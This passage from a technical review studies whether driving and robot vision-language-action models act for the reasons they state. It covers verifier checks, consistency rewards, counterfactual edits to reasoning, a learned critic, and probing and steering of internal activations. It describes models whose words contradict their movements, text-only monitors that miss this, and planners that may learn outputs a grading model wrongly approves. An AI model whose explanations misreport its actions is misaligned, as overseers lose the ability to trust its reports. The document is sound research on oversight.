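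Comparing the movements with the plan seems to matter, not just having several to choose from. Another method also sampled ten movements but chose among them with a value function learned from demonstrations. It did well on familiar tasks, but on new combinations it overestimated the robot's progress and succeeded only 16% of the time. GPT-4o could judge steps that were not in the robot's training data because it has much broader knowledge of objects and language.

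A pass from GPT-4o is less reliable when the robot is in difficulty. If a proportion p of the proposed sequences would really achieve the step, and GPT-4o passes a proportion h of the good ones and f of the bad ones, the chance that the first sequence to pass is good is

P(good | pass) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose GPT-4o passes 90% of good sequences and 10% of bad ones, and its errors are independent. If 90% of the sequences are good, a sequence that passes is good about 99% of the time. This falls to 69% if 20% are good, and to 16% if only 2% are good. In the last case, at least one of ten sequences would still pass about 71% of the time, and most sequences that pass would be bad.

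An overseer could get a warning by having GPT-4o judge all ten sequences instead of stopping at the first success. If nine pass, the robot is probably in a familiar situation. If only one passes, it would be safer for the robot to stop and ask for help.

### Perfect predictions and long delays

SEAL's predictions came from the same simulator in which the robot performed the tasks. When a sequence passes, the program sets all the other copies of the simulator to the state in which that sequence ended. The predicted outcome is therefore always the actual outcome, and the success rates measure how well the method works when its predictions are perfect.

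A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room. Wu and colleagues suggest both but tested neither. Small prediction errors would matter most in grasping, where a few millimetres can decide whether an object stays in the gripper. They would also build up, because each new movement depends on the predicted images of the previous ones.

Generating and checking ten sequences took an average of 347 milliseconds per step of movement, compared with 147 for one. This average understates the wait before each step of the plan, because it spreads the time for each check over many small movements. A single answer from GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds, and a real robot could not begin a step of its plan until one sequence had passed the check. Putting two objects in a basket would require four checks, one for each grasp and placement, so the robot would stand still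 for at least 28 to 40 seconds in total. During a wait, a person might move the objects or step into the robot's path. Newer models may well answer faster, but the robot would still need to look at the scene again before moving.

### Harm between the first image and the last

GPT-4o receives no images from the middle of the movement. If the arm hit someone's hand on the way to the basket, the final images might show only the soup in the right place. A glass knocked off the table might be out of view by the end. Even if the damage were visible, GPT-4o might not report it, because its prompt covers only whether the robot achieved the step.

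GPT-4o also makes mistakes about the final images. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes misjudges whether the gripper is touching an object, especially in close-ups from the wrist camera, and that it does worse when one object hides another. Robots are most likely to drop something or pick up the wrong item in these cases.

The missing information about the movement would be easy to recover in simulation. The simulator calculates the position of every object throughout each sequence, so a program could reject any sequence in which the arm hits something, moves too fast or enters a forbidden area. GPT-4o would then only have to judge whether the step was complete. A real robot would also need a monitor to detect failures as it moves, because its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

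SEAL checks each outcome against the current step of the plan. It does not test whether the steps suit the scene or are consistent with the rest of the reasoning, which matters more in self-driving cars. If the plan is to put a metal bowl in the microwave, SEAL will reject movements that miss the microwave and choose one that puts the bowl inside.

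## Self-driving cars that explain themselves

In 2018, researchers trained a separate model to explain the output of a driving controller that had already been trained. Newer models, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, write a reason first and then plan a trajectory, the car's path over the next few seconds. SEAL checks only whether a robot's movement achieves the current step of its plan. Researchers who study driving models also test whether the stated reason fits the scene and whether it affects the trajectory. Training can make reasons and trajectories agree more often, but a reason can agree with the trajectory and still have almost no effect on it.

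### An explanation tied to the controller's attention

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations, which draw on a system's internal state, from rationalizations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. The explanations in Frogger were rationalizations. Kim and colleagues built a driving system that could produce both kinds and compared the results.

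The controller receives dashcam video and measurements such as the car's speed, and predicts the acceleration and the change of course. It divides each image into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and computes a vector x_i that describes each region. An attention mechanism gives each region a weight α_i, and the weights add up to 1. The controller then works from the weighted sum

y = Σ α_i x_i

If the region with a red traffic light has a weight of 0.9, the sum consists mostly of information about the light.

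The researchers trained the controller first, froze it, and then trained a separate network to write explanations. This network also receives the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course. It came in three versions:

- With strong alignment, the network receives y, the same weighted information that the controller uses.
- With weak alignment, it has attention weights of its own, and training penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these and the controller's weights. If the controller gives a traffic light 0.8 and the car ahead 0.2, and the network gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.19.
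- In the rationalization version, the network has its own weights and no penalty.

Strong alignment guarantees that a region with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to either the commands or the explanation, but it does not show which feature of a region mattered. If the delivery robot's camera put the dark tile and the person in the same region, the controller could respond to the tile while the explanation mentioned the person. A region with a high weight may also have no influence on the commands. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work that filtered out attended regions with no effect. That filtering removed about 60% of the highlighted area, but they left it for later research.

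The training text is another weakness. The researchers had online workers watch 6,984 videos of people driving, imagine that they were driving instructors, and write down what the driver did and why. Kim and colleagues concede that these are observers' guesses about a human driver.

In one clip, the controller attended to the car in front. The aligned versions gave the slow car ahead as the reason, while the rationalization version wrote that the car was turning right. But across 250 clips, judges accepted 66.0% of explanations with weak alignment (165 clips), 64.0% of rationalizations (160) and 62.4% of explanations with strong alignment (156). These gaps are too small to rank the versions. As in the Frogger study, the judges watched a person's actions, so their ratings measure only how plausible the explanations were.

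Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment did worst because it forces the explanation to use everything the controller attends to, including places where a stop sign could have been but was not. If so, people may find an explanation less convincing because it is closer to what the controller used.

### How Alpamayo gets from a reason to a trajectory

In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the language layer is a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason. It receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a driving decision to its causes, such as nudging right to avoid construction barriers. A smaller network, the action expert, then generates 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. A program converts these into a path.

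Engineers train these parts in stages:

1. They train the vision-language model to predict trajectories as series of 128 codes, two for each time step. They also train the action expert to produce trajectories from the vision-language model's internal results, but block the expert's errors from changing that model.
2. They fine-tune the vision-language model on 700,000 video segments with written chains of causation.
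3. They use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, the trajectory and the agreement between them.

The two parts are therefore more separate than they would be in a single network that writes and acts, but less separate than a language model and a control policy made by different companies.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the interface in more detail. The vision-language model stores intermediate results for every piece of its input and every word it writes. Each layer of the action expert can use all the results from the matching layer of the vision-language model. The expert can therefore use the reasoning, but it can also use the images directly, much like the agent with the re-routed decoder in the Causal Self-Talk experiments.

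The written reasons come from observers, as they did in 2018. To label a video, a person or a model such as GPT-5 first identifies possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, and only then uses the following six seconds to determine what the driver decided. This order prevents a label from attributing the driver's braking to a later event.

NVIDIA found that reasoning improved the car's driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories had an average error of 0.99 metres for a model that had learned only trajectories and 0.87 metres for the model that also reasoned. In 75 hard simulated scenarios, the share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error. A test car also drove through city streets without human intervention. The system took 99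 milliseconds to produce each plan, including 70 to write the reasoning.

These gains do not show that the car acts for the reasons it gives. As with earlier robot models, much of the benefit may come from training on reasoning, not from using it at run time.

NVIDIA has since released larger models. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters and can follow commands such as "turn left in 200m", according to NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs*. Alpamayo 2 Super combines a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 2-billion-parameter action expert, and NVIDIA trained it further with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) presents the Alpamayo family as a basis for robotaxis, so the reliability of the models' reasoning may soon matter to passengers.

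### Rewarding words that match the movement

Training by imitation alone left many mismatches between the model's text and the car's trajectory. In one example, the model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the trajectory the car stopped halfway and never started again.

To reduce such mismatches, NVIDIA added a consistency reward. A program converts the trajectory into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The reward is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program cannot interpret the text. For a separate reward, another model compares the reasoning with the labelled reasoning for the scene and grades it from 0 to 5.

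The table shows how different combinations of rewards affected a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Rewards | Trajectory error | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

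Rewarding only the reasoning made the text much better, but it matched the car's own movement less well. An overseer who read the text without checking the trajectory would have trusted the system more, even though it had become less consistent. Adding a reward for consistency between the text and the trajectory corrected this, although about one plan in seven still failed the consistency check.

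The consistency check covers only the car's actions, not what caused them. If the car brakes for a red light and the text gives a pedestrian as the reason, the program still gives a consistency score of 1. The reasoning grade might reveal the error, but only by comparing the text with the reason an observer gave.

During training, the trajectory codes let reinforcement learning adjust words and movement within one model, but in use a separate network, the action expert, generates the trajectory. Consistency between words and movement learned with the codes therefore has to carry over to the action expert, and testers should measure it on the trajectories the car will follow.

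Checking that the text and the trajectory are consistent is harder still in a moving car. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points out that the text often refers to the scene, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. To check a statement that the car will pass to the left of a truck, a monitor would also need to know where the truck is.

### Editing the reasons

Foutter and colleagues define causal faithfulness by what happens when a tester intervenes on the reasoning trace. Let o be the observation, z the trace, a the trajectory and π the model. In the usual notation for interventions, do(z′) means that the tester replaces the trace with z′ and changes nothing else. The trace affects the trajectory if, for some replacement,

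π(a | o, do(z′)) ≠ π(a | o, do(z))

Causal faithfulness also requires the trajectory to change in the way that the replacement text z′ implies. If the tester replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear, keep going", the car should plan to keep going. If it swerves instead, the text affects the trajectory but does not explain it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning of four driving models while leaving the images unchanged. Since any edit might disturb a model, they compared each one with a harmless rewording of the same text:

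Δ = D(a_edit, a_own) − D(a_reworded, a_own)

Here a_own is the trajectory that follows the model's own text, and D is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a rewording moves it by 0.3 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres. Δ is then expressed as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

The table gives results for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events. AutoVLA is a single model that writes its reasoning and then generates codes for the car's movements. Alpamayo-R1 (R1) is the published version, which was trained without reinforcement learning.

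| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 17.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Negate the decision | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
| Have a language model rewrite the decision | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |

AutoVLA needs some reasoning in its input, but the content of that reasoning matters less. Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its reasoning in all three tests that change the decision, but the largest effect is less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

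That measure may understate the text's importance. Blanking the cameras removes all visual information about the road, whereas changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move even a car that follows the text perfectly by only a metre or two. The measure also ignores direction, so a shift away from the side named in the text counts as much as a shift toward it.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited text with the unedited trajectories. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's text described a move to the left or right. The trajectory ended on that side in 71 of them, slightly less often than expected by chance. R1's trajectory matched its text in 59 of 121 scenes, and AutoVLA's did in 66 of 74.

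This comparison probably underrates Alpamayo. The moves Alpamayo describes include nudges, in which the car shifts briefly within its lane and then returns, but the test uses only the end of the trajectory. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left around a parked van and still finish on the right. On another dataset, AutoVLA's typical left and right trajectories ended 7 metres apart, about the width of two lanes, so the moves it described there were probably mostly turns, which are much easier to score.

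Still, the two kinds of faithfulness can differ widely, as they do in AutoVLA. It nearly always goes in the direction given in its text, yet negating the decision in that text hardly changes the trajectory. An overseer who compares words with behaviour would probably trust AutoVLA most, even though editing the words shows that they have more influence in Alpamayo 1.5.

Manalu and colleagues then removed from the images the objects that each model had given as reasons. The new reasoning never treated the missing object as present, which is good evidence that the text responds to the scene. But the trajectory did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

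*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a stronger effect of the text in a closed-loop test, where each movement of the car determines what its cameras show next. Alpamayo 1.5 drove in CARLA, a driving simulator, and the researchers inserted reasoning about a car while it was on an empty city road. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own reasoning, a difference of about a third of the route.

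On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 tended to get stuck while its reasoning described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When the researchers inserted reasoning that called for acceleration, the model completed the route in every trial, so the invented obstacles were probably part of what had stopped it. The reasoning was causally faithful but false about the world, so an overseer would need to check it against the scene as well as the car's movement.

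The results in CARLA are compatible with the smaller shifts in the recorded scenes. A slight reduction in speed adds up as the car repeatedly replans, and an empty road gives the action expert few visual cues that could outweigh the text. CARLA is also out of distribution for Alpamayo, which may make the model depend more on the text than it would on a real street.

Both studies found that edits affected R1 less consistently or less strongly than they affected Alpamayo 1.5. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which is plausible because NVIDIA rewarded consistency. But the models may also differ in other ways. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1.5 as built on Cosmos-Reason2, while the original R1 design used Cosmos-Reason.

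### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. To see whether the two improve together, they used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, people judged whether the explanation had changed and whether it had improved or worsened. The researchers separately measured the change in trajectory error.

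According to *Drive the Thoughts*, driving often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. If the trajectory depended mainly on the reasoning, we would expect driving and reasoning to improve together more often. However, an unchanged explanation may already have been correct, and the action expert may have become better at carrying it out. The comparison therefore gives some reason to doubt that the trajectory depends mainly on the reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than editing the reasoning text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

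A similar gap appears across models. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about the causes of a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have driven on if the green light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models' scores on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of their trajectories, although with so few models, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

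Training a model to drive may weaken its causal reasoning. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built from, and the driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on causal reasoning questions.

### Five checks and a critic

Foutter and colleagues then tried to train a more faithful planner. Theirs is a single vision-language model, so its parts are less separate than Alpamayo's. It writes a description of the scene, a justification and the name of a manoeuvre, followed by 24 waypoints that cover the next six seconds. They check five links:

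1. The description of the scene matches the camera image.
2. The justification fits the scene.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The waypoints carry out the manoeuvre.
5. The waypoints match what the justification says about the car's movement.

Suppose the planner writes that a cyclist is crossing, that the car must let the cyclist pass, and that the manoeuvre is "yield", but the waypoints show the car speeding up. The first three checks would pass and the last two would fail. The fifth can also fail alone. If the justification describes a complete stop but the waypoints only slow the car down, the car may be yielding correctly and still contradict its explanation.

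The researchers built a critic called Pinocchio to apply these checks during training. They collected 40,000 examples of reasoning and waypoints. Some came from the planner or from existing annotations, and others contained deliberate errors, such as a justification taken from a different scene. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent, and the researchers trained Pinocchio, a much smaller model, to predict the labels. On 250 examples kept out of training, its accuracy averaged 87%, after correcting for unequal numbers of consistent and inconsistent cases.

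During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward was

r = −ADE + Σ ln P_e + r_format

ADE is the average distance in metres between the planned waypoints and those of a human driver. P_e is the probability that Pinocchio assigns to link e being consistent, and r_format rewards output in the correct format. If all five probabilities are 0.95, their logarithms add up to −0.26, but if one falls to 0.05, the total drops to −3.20. A single clear contradiction therefore lowers the planner's reward as much as adding nearly 3 metres to the ADE would.

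The researchers trained on about 100,000 scenarios from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio with rewarding only low trajectory error, and with having an ordinary vision-language model grade the reasoning, as NVIDIA does. The table shows how often each check passed:

| Check | Before reinforcement learning | Trajectory error only | Model as judge | Pinocchio |
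|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Scene and justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and waypoints | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Justification and waypoints | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Overall consistency | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Average trajectory error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

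The planner's explanations were internally consistent 95% of the time even before reinforcement learning. Most failures were mismatches between the explanation and the image or the movement. An overseer who checks only whether an explanation is internally consistent would therefore miss most of them.

Pinocchio raised overall consistency the most, and its trajectory error was only about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward alone. The judge model did better on the two checks that involve the scene, which Pinocchio also predicts least accurately.

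The comparison favours Pinocchio because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results. Pinocchio learned to predict Gemini's verdicts, so a planner trained to satisfy Pinocchio may also have learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly approves. On 100 examples that four people also judged, Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check and excluding ties. That agreement is good, but the remaining disagreement is larger than Pinocchio's lead of 3.9 percentage points over the model used as a judge. A group of people grading the final planners would give a fairer result.

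Passing all five checks is necessary for causal faithfulness but not sufficient, because the model may still generate waypoints without using its reasoning. A red light in the image could separately produce the words "stop for the red light" and waypoints that brake, so editing the words would not change the waypoints.

One of the other training methods targeted this problem more directly. It replaced the planner's reasoning with reasoning for a different manoeuvre, and rewarded the planner if its original waypoints then became less probable. Overall consistency was 43.9%, almost the same as with the reward for trajectory error alone. But the five checks do not measure whether the reasoning affects the waypoints, so this result does not show whether the method worked. Testing that would require edits like those Manalu and colleagues made to Alpamayo.

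### Hazards added to 66 scenes

Faithful reasoning should matter most when something unusual happens. To test faithfulness in such cases, Foutter and colleagues took 66 German scenes and had Gemini add one hazard to each image, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. They then compared each model's outputs for the original and altered scenes.

Gemini then graded the response from 0 to 2 in three ways. The words had to identify the hazard and state a sensible reaction. The trajectory had to change appropriately, for example by braking or steering away. For the overall score, the words and the trajectory had to fit both the hazard and each other. The table shows how often each model received a 2:

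| Model | Words | Trajectory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Planner trained with a model as judge | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained on trajectory error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe Pinocchio's overall result as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo. If each scene was run once, Pinocchio's 7.6% is five successful scenes and Alpamayo's 4.6% is three. If the two models were equally good, so that each of the eight successes was equally likely to come from either, a split of five to three or more uneven would occur about 73% of the time. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that Pinocchio's planner handles hazards more faithfully than Alpamayo.

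The low scores for all the models are more informative. Pinocchio's planner changed its trajectory appropriately in about 21 scenes but properly explained the hazard in only about 12. So in at least nine scenes it reacted well without a good explanation, and an overseer who relied on its explanations would have missed these successes.

The opposite error, in which the text describes a safe action that the trajectory doesn't carry out, is more dangerous. In a scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, but its trajectory steered without slowing down. The planner trained only on trajectory error wrote that it should slow down and then sped up. A monitor that read only the text would have recorded the hazard as handled in both cases. Pinocchio's planner braked and gave an explanation consistent with braking.

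These rates may not apply to real roads. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, so an added fire or cyclist could have confused them in ways that a real one would not. Gemini both created the hazards and graded the responses, although the researchers withheld the intended hazard from the grader and adjusted its instructions using other scenes that people had scored.

The planners trained with Pinocchio and the other rewards also never drove a car, even in simulation. Each produced a six-second plan from recorded images, and its plan did not affect the images that followed. A driving system replans continually, so it might detect a hazard it first missed and still brake in time. But a small error might also put the car in a position unlike anything in its training data, where both the words and the trajectory become less reliable.

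## Reading and changing a robot model's internal signals

In the test by Foutter and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down. If the car had braked, its words and movement would have agreed, but that would not have shown whether it braked because of the cyclist. To look for the cause of an action, researchers can record the numbers inside a VLA as it runs, work out what some of them represent, and change them to see how the robot responds. These methods can change how a robot moves and detect some failures, but no study seems to have used them to fully test an explanation of a robot's action.

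### Matching directions to words

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces lists of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward layers, which process each part of the input separately. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

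FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

Here x is the layer's input. Each w_i is a value vector, a direction that the model learned in training and that stays the same for every input. The activation f_i(x) determines how much of that vector the layer adds.

A language model's last step converts a vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers applied this step to individual value vectors and listed the words with the highest scores. The list for one vector in π0-FAST, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, includes "fast" and "quickly". The lists for several vectors in OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, consist almost entirely of versions of "up".

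To test whether such word-like directions survive robot training, Häon and colleagues sampled ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and of the vision-language model it started from. They looked for vectors where at least 4 of the top 30 words followed a common pattern, and found them at similar rates in both models. The directions had survived, but this does not show that the robot's movements depend on them.

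To steer the robot, the researchers choose a set S of value vectors with related words and fix their activations at a value α. This changes the layer's output by

Δ = Σ_{i ∈ S} (α − f_i(x)) w_i

If a "slow" vector has an activation of 0.5 and α is 10, the output shifts by 9.5 times that vector. Later layers use the altered output, which can change the robot's commands.

### What steering did to the arm

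Häon and colleagues first steered OpenVLA in the ten simulated tasks of LIBERO's Long suite, using sets of 10 or 20 of its roughly 350,000 value vectors. The arm moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones, and up to 148.5% further in some settings. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so steering had almost no effect or a slightly reversed one in at least one setting. "Up" vectors from the later half of the network moved the arm about 12 times as far as those from the earlier half.

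The physical tests used π0-FAST on a UR5 robot arm. The researchers fine-tuned the model on demonstrations at three heights for one task and three speeds for another, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. They then set six value vectors to an activation of 10. In ten runs per setting, the "low" vectors produced the lowest movements, and random vectors had little effect. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. But the "high" vectors barely changed the arm's height, and the "fast" vectors barely changed the commanded speed. Häon and colleagues suggest that the robot's normal movement may already count as high and fast.

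The "slow" vectors reduced the size of the commanded movements. To compare all the settings on the same scenes, the researchers calculated the steered commands at each moment but had the arm execute only the unsteered ones. The result therefore does not show that a robot steered to be slow would still finish its task.

These experiments show that changing the policy's activations can change its behavior, but not that the policy normally sets its speed this way. The word labels are also imprecise. Two of the six "low" vectors have "high" among their top words, and Häon and colleagues warn that a "slow" set may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

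Steering at a constant strength can also be dangerous. In an example from *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it raised the robot's arm so far that the arm hit the top of a microwave. The paper proposes a second controller that adjusts the steering strength as the robot moves.

### Present, used or open to steering

An overseer needs to know which of the following claims an experiment supports:

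| Method | What the researcher does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a simple formula to predict a fact from the activations | The information is present |
| Removing or blocking | Takes away a signal that normally occurs | The policy uses it |
| Steering | Sets a signal to a chosen value | The policy can be pushed by it |

A linear probe has the form φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is a vector of activations and w and b are learned. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) trained two probes on each of 33 layers of OpenVLA to predict facts such as whether one object is on top of another or whether the gripper has grasped something. Such probes can show only that the activations contain information, and the Causal Self-Talk experiments showed that an agent may not use such information.

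In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed a robot's instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four models still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Yet in the two models they probed, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly. An overseer who trusted the probes would have expected the robot to pick up that object. The probes' success is not very surprising, though, because they used activations from the positions of the instruction's own words.

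A probe that predicts failure can make a good alarm even if the policy doesn't use anything the probe measures. *Progress Probes* (2026) uses a linear probe on π0.5 as a lightweight runtime check. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests what the policy does use by blocking connections inside π0.5 and OpenVLA and observing which behaviour breaks down. It concludes that the meaning of an instruction only partly controls these robots, and that the degree of control depends on the model's design.

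### Named features that push the wrong way

A single activation often mixes several kinds of information. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rebuilding each activation vector x from a few directions, called features, out of a large set. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ α_i

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and α_i is the strength of feature i. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance.

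In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three VLAs and gave the features names from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They kept a name only if it was correct at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new episodes. This is evidence that the VLAs' internal signals contain the information these names describe.

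They then tested whether strengthening the features would change how the robot moved. In OpenVLA, strengthening one feature worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in the direction the feature was named for rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random features barely moved the arm. In π0.5, the features moved the arm in the opposite direction. Strengthening the feature for forward movement along one axis cut the share of such steps to 6%, compared with 48% for random features.

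The name was accurate, because the feature was active when the robot was about to move in that direction. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to the way π0.5 encodes its decisions. An overseer therefore cannot rely on a feature's name, even an accurate one, to predict what strengthening the feature will do. Strengthening a feature for moving away from a person could send the arm towards them.

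The features helped detect failures in simulation. On π0.5, an alarm based on them caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful episodes. An alarm based on all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On a real robot, neither was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little evidence of failure to detect. Of the versions they had chosen in advance, the best caught 8 of 11 failures in one task, with one false alarm.

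### Does the signal represent an object or a place?

A feature that is active whenever a robot reaches for a cup could represent the cup or the place where the cup usually stands. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tried to tell these apart by recording π0.5's activations during one task and inserting them during another. In simulation, the robot's commands were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time. A real UR10e arm switched to the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials with one pair of tasks, 18 of 26 with the pair reversed, and none of the 49 trials without inserted activations.

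When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, even when nothing was there. They conclude that the activations represent a movement to fixed coordinates. But they replaced activations in two of the final layers of the part that generates movements, and doing this so late in the computation is close to replaying a recorded movement. The arm might have gone to the old position even if earlier layers represented the object itself.

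In another experiment, they deleted the instruction and edited the activations at its position in the language part of the model. The edits restored the robot's choice of goal in four of five VLAs, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. These activations can therefore determine the robot's goal.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) describes a more precise way to tell whether a signal represents an object or a place. Suppose a robot has to pick up an apple on its left, with a banana on its right. The researcher inserts a signal from a run in which the robot reached for a banana on the left. The arm should now go right if the signal represents the banana, but still go left if it represents the place.

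### Checking a narrator's claim

Suppose the delivery robot's narrator outputs "I turned left to avoid a person." To check this sentence against the policy's internal signals, a study would have to:

1. Measure the policy's signal for a person at the moment of the turn.
2. Compare the signal with the narrator's statement over many turns.
3. Remove the signal, leave the camera image unchanged, and see whether the robot still turns.

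In the 95 doorways with a person, the first two steps would probably support the narrator's explanation, because the network may well represent the person even if that signal doesn't affect what the robot does. The third step could show that the explanation is wrong. If the robot still turns without the signal for a person, but drives straight on without the signal for a dark tile, the tile is more likely to be the cause.

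Even the third step can mislead. People and dark tiles nearly always appeared together in training, so their signals may overlap, and removing one could weaken the other. A network may also hold several copies of the same information. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. A robot that keeps turning may therefore still be responding to people through another feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also points out that each action changes the scene, which changes the next set of activations. The first command after a signal is changed is therefore probably the clearest evidence.

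An autoencoder can also lose information the robot needs. One of Grant and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced over 95% of the variation in π0.5's activations, after averaging them over 50 positions. When the robot ran on the rebuilt activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

No robot study appears to have completed all three steps, although *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) examines a VLA whose language and actions diverge. Ahmed and colleagues came fairly close. They measured features, intervened on some of them, and had a language model write notes about failures. But the language model wrote its notes from the features, so there was no independent statement to check against them. When asked about grasps and movements in OpenVLA's runs, the language model gave answers that matched the internal record 85% to 89% of the time, but its notes identified the right type of failure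 in only 15 of 48 cases. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the main problem was probably the record, which did not cover every stage of the task. An explanation can therefore match the policy's recorded signals and still be wrong about what happened.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compared internal and stated reasons in a text-only agent. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation, for example to correct a fact or define a term. Probes estimated which of five reasons its activations represented, and a classifier identified the reason in its written reasoning. The two matched better at the end of the reasoning than before it started. By the end, however, the activations also encoded the text the model had just written, so the probes may have recovered that text. Mendi and Bent edited the written reasoning but not the activations.

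A composite system with a separate narrator would avoid this problem. The narrator's words never enter the policy's network, so a probe on the policy cannot pick them up.

### Policies that never learned from text

Häon and colleagues' method works only if the policy was built from a language model. A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning has no vocabulary, so researchers cannot convert its value vectors into words. They can still look for directions in its internal signals that match human concepts if they supply the labels themselves.

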